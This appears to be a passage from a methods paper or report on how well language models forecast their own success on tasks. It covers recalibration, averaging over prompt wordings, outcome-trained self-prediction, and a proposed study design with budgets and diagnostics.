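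Well-calibrated forecasts can still be almost useless. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) recalibrated several measures of uncertainty about whether a program would pass its tests. For the model DeepSeekCoder, the Brier score fell from 0.300 to 0.224, a large improvement. But the Brier skill score, which measures proportional improvement over always forecasting the average pass rate, was about 0.001. The best skill score for another model, QwenCoder, was 0.041.

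*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar result for models that label texts. Recalibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03 but left the confidence scores uninformative. The paper attributes this to recalibration destroying the models' ability to discriminate. But an increasing transformation, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope a, can't do that because it preserves the order of the forecasts. The original scores probably contained little information, which their wide spread had hidden.

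Some methods that look more sophisticated improve forecasts mainly by lowering them. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of each coding agent's estimates from before and after an attempt. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. Taking the lower number can only push forecasts down, which helps any forecaster who is too confident. Recalibration helped GPT far more without a second estimate, but it needs past outcomes, which an evaluator facing a new kind of task may not have.

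### Steadier forecasts

Averaging several forecasts helps to the extent that they disagree for reasons unrelated to the item. If every phrasing and response scale counts as acceptable, the invented forecast components from the section on elicitation give the following reliabilities for ranking items.

| Forecasts averaged per item | Noise variance in the forecast | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0120 | 0.46 |
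| 5 repeats of the same question | 0.0112 | 0.49 |
| 2 phrasings × 2 scales | 0.0058 | 0.65 |

The noise adds directly to the expected Brier score if it is unrelated to the outcomes. Asking four differently worded questions therefore lowers the expected score by about 0.006, while asking the same question five times lowers it by less than 0.001.

Evidence from real models is mixed on how much prompt wording matters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested forecasts of world events and found no substantial gain from averaging over prompts, because the models gave similar probabilities under all of them. Brier scores differed by less than about 0.01 between prompts. Wording mattered more in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), where changing only the prompt moved the confidence of between 4.0% and 9.1% of trivia answers across a threshold of 0.8. One paraphrase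 raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both alternative prompts lowered Claude Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. The best phrasing for one model may therefore be a worse choice for another.

The same paper tested a fixed blend of different confidence signals. The blend slightly improved most of DeepSeek's results and worsened most of Sonnet's, but the intervals for the changes in Brier score and AUROC all included zero. Averaging over equally good phrasings only reduces noise, whereas blending a good signal with a bad one can be worse than using the good one alone.

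### Better-informed forecasts

A forecaster that can't tell which items a model will solve needs new information, such as other models' results, because recalibration and averaging don't add any. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's predictions about its own behavior added little to the average measured behavior of other models. A trained combination of the two performed about as well as whichever was better for a given evaluation.

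Training an agent on outcomes can also make its forecasts more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent to state, at every step of a task, its probability of eventual success. Part of the reward is 1 minus the Brier score of each forecast, which is highest on average when the agent states the true probability.

In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success didn't decline. The AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. Training the agent only to state a confidence in the right format raised this AUROC by 0.02, and the interval included zero. Each version had a single training run, so the effect of the training seed on these gains is unknown.

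The stage an attempt has reached can by itself be a strong predictor of whether it will succeed. In a related experiment on recorded attempts, trained confidence reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 in three environments, but a predictor that used only step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86.

In live use, the trained agent mostly learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. This weakness limits its use as a monitor but hardly matters for forecasts made in advance.

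### A study that would separate the facets

*Blind Spots* comes closest to the study that is needed, but it used only one wording of the forecast question and one of each problem. Its 32 attempts per problem could instead be split into four runs of each of eight wordings of the problem. With the worked example's variance components, this split would raise the noise ceiling for ranking items from 0.92 to 0.98 when the ranking is meant to generalize to other wordings.

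A full study would cross the facets on both sides. The researchers would state in advance that the main target is each item's success rate, averaged over acceptable wordings and runs. They would ask forecasters to predict exactly that rate, so that no forecaster is marked down for correctly predicting something else. The study would cover 40 tasks with 20 items each.

| Part of the study | Design | Calls per model |
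|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 800 items × 10 prompt wordings × 2 runs | 16,000 |
| Self-forecasts | 800 items × 12 elicitation wordings × 2 prompt wordings | 19,200 |
| Repeated self-forecasts | The same 24 questions again for 200 items | 4,800 |
| Forecasts for AI agents in general | Same design as the self-forecasts and their repeats | 24,000 |
| Total | | 64,000 |

With eight models, the study would take 512,000 calls, three-quarters of which would produce only a short forecast. The total is larger than the 350,000 grades in Anand's study but of the same order of magnitude.

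The 12 elicitation wordings are four phrasings on each of three scales: 0 to 100, 0 to 20, and verbal labels. The researchers should assign a probability to each verbal label beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues at first used the success rate of the answers that had received each label, which was circular, and then switched to fixed values. Three scales are too few to estimate how much scales vary in general, so the analysis should treat them as fixed and report each one separately.

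Forty tasks would put the 95% interval for the task component at roughly 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. Ten wordings would give a much wider interval for the wording component, with an upper limit of 3.3 times the estimate, so more wordings would be the first addition if the budget were larger. With the worked example's components, the standard error for an average over new tasks would be 3.3 points.

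Eight hundred items should also be enough to measure discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 items per model, and their intervals for the AUROC of forecasts made before the attempt were about ±0.13 or ±0.14. Eight times as many items would shrink that margin to about ±0.05, or somewhat more because items in the same task resemble each other. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* had 1,140 items, so 800 is realistic.

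Each forecast would show the model one of the ten prompt wordings, and each item would appear under two of them. This would make it possible to detect errors that forecasts and outcomes share.

| Source of the trouble | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Seed | Runs of the same item and wording often disagree, and forecasts correlate much better with averages over runs than with single runs |
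| Prompt wording | Forecasts match results under the wording the model saw better than results under the other nine, or the average gap changes with the wording |
| Item | Forecasts track the averages of tasks but not which items within a task the model will solve |
| Task | The gap between forecasts and success rates differs widely between tasks, and recalibration on some tasks fails on others |
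| Elicitation wording | The order of the forecasts changes with the phrasing or scale, and averaging over them improves the correlation |
| Constant bias | The gap is about the same everywhere, and recalibration on half of the tasks corrects the other half |
| Lack of self-knowledge | Self-forecasts predict a model's results no better than its forecasts for AI agents in general |

If measurement noise is the main problem, averaging should raise the correlation between forecasts and scores by a predictable amount. With the invented variance components and a true correlation of 0.6, single forecasts and single runs would correlate at about 0.30, and the full averages at about 0.51. If averaging raises the estimated reliabilities but barely changes the correlation, the noise estimates are wrong or the forecasts and scores share errors. If the correlation rises as predicted but stays far below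 the maximum that the two reliabilities allow, the forecaster lacks information about the items.

To test a model's self-knowledge, the researchers should subtract the other seven models' average success rate on each item from the model's own, which leaves what is particular to that model. They would then check whether the difference between the model's two kinds of forecast predicts this remainder. With 800 independent items, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.035, so the study could detect a correlation of 0.15 in a single model, but not one as small as the 0.037 that Moran and Whiting found.

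Several precautions would protect the results:

- Forecasts and attempts take place in separate conversations, with hidden reasoning switched off or limited for short problems so that the model can't solve them while forecasting.
- The researchers switch off caching and check that repeated calls return new responses.
- They count unreadable forecasts by wording instead of dropping them.
- They fit any recalibration on half of the tasks and test it on the other half.

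The last split has to keep related items together. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic by template within each level of difficulty, so most of the original questions behind the pilot templates reappeared in the test data at another level. A split without this overlap left the single-attempt results unchanged but made the correction for 16 attempts look worse.

Eight models would be too few to study how well forecasts rank models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four benchmarks, and its generalizability coefficient was still too uncertain to be useful. The proposed study would treat its models as fixed and report results for each.

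For agents that work for many minutes on each problem, 16,000 attempts per model may cost too much. A smaller study could use 40 tasks with 10 items each, give each item two of the ten wordings, and run each combination twice. That takes 1,600 attempts per model, plus 3,200 forecasts if the model makes four forecasts per item about itself and four about AI agents in general. At the $0.23 that Kaddour and colleagues paid for a standard review of a patch, the forecasts would cost about $740. The standard error for an average over new tasks would be 3.5 points, almost as good as the full study's 3.3. The ceiling for ranking items would fall from 0.98 to 0.89, and the estimates of the interactions with wording would be much less precise.
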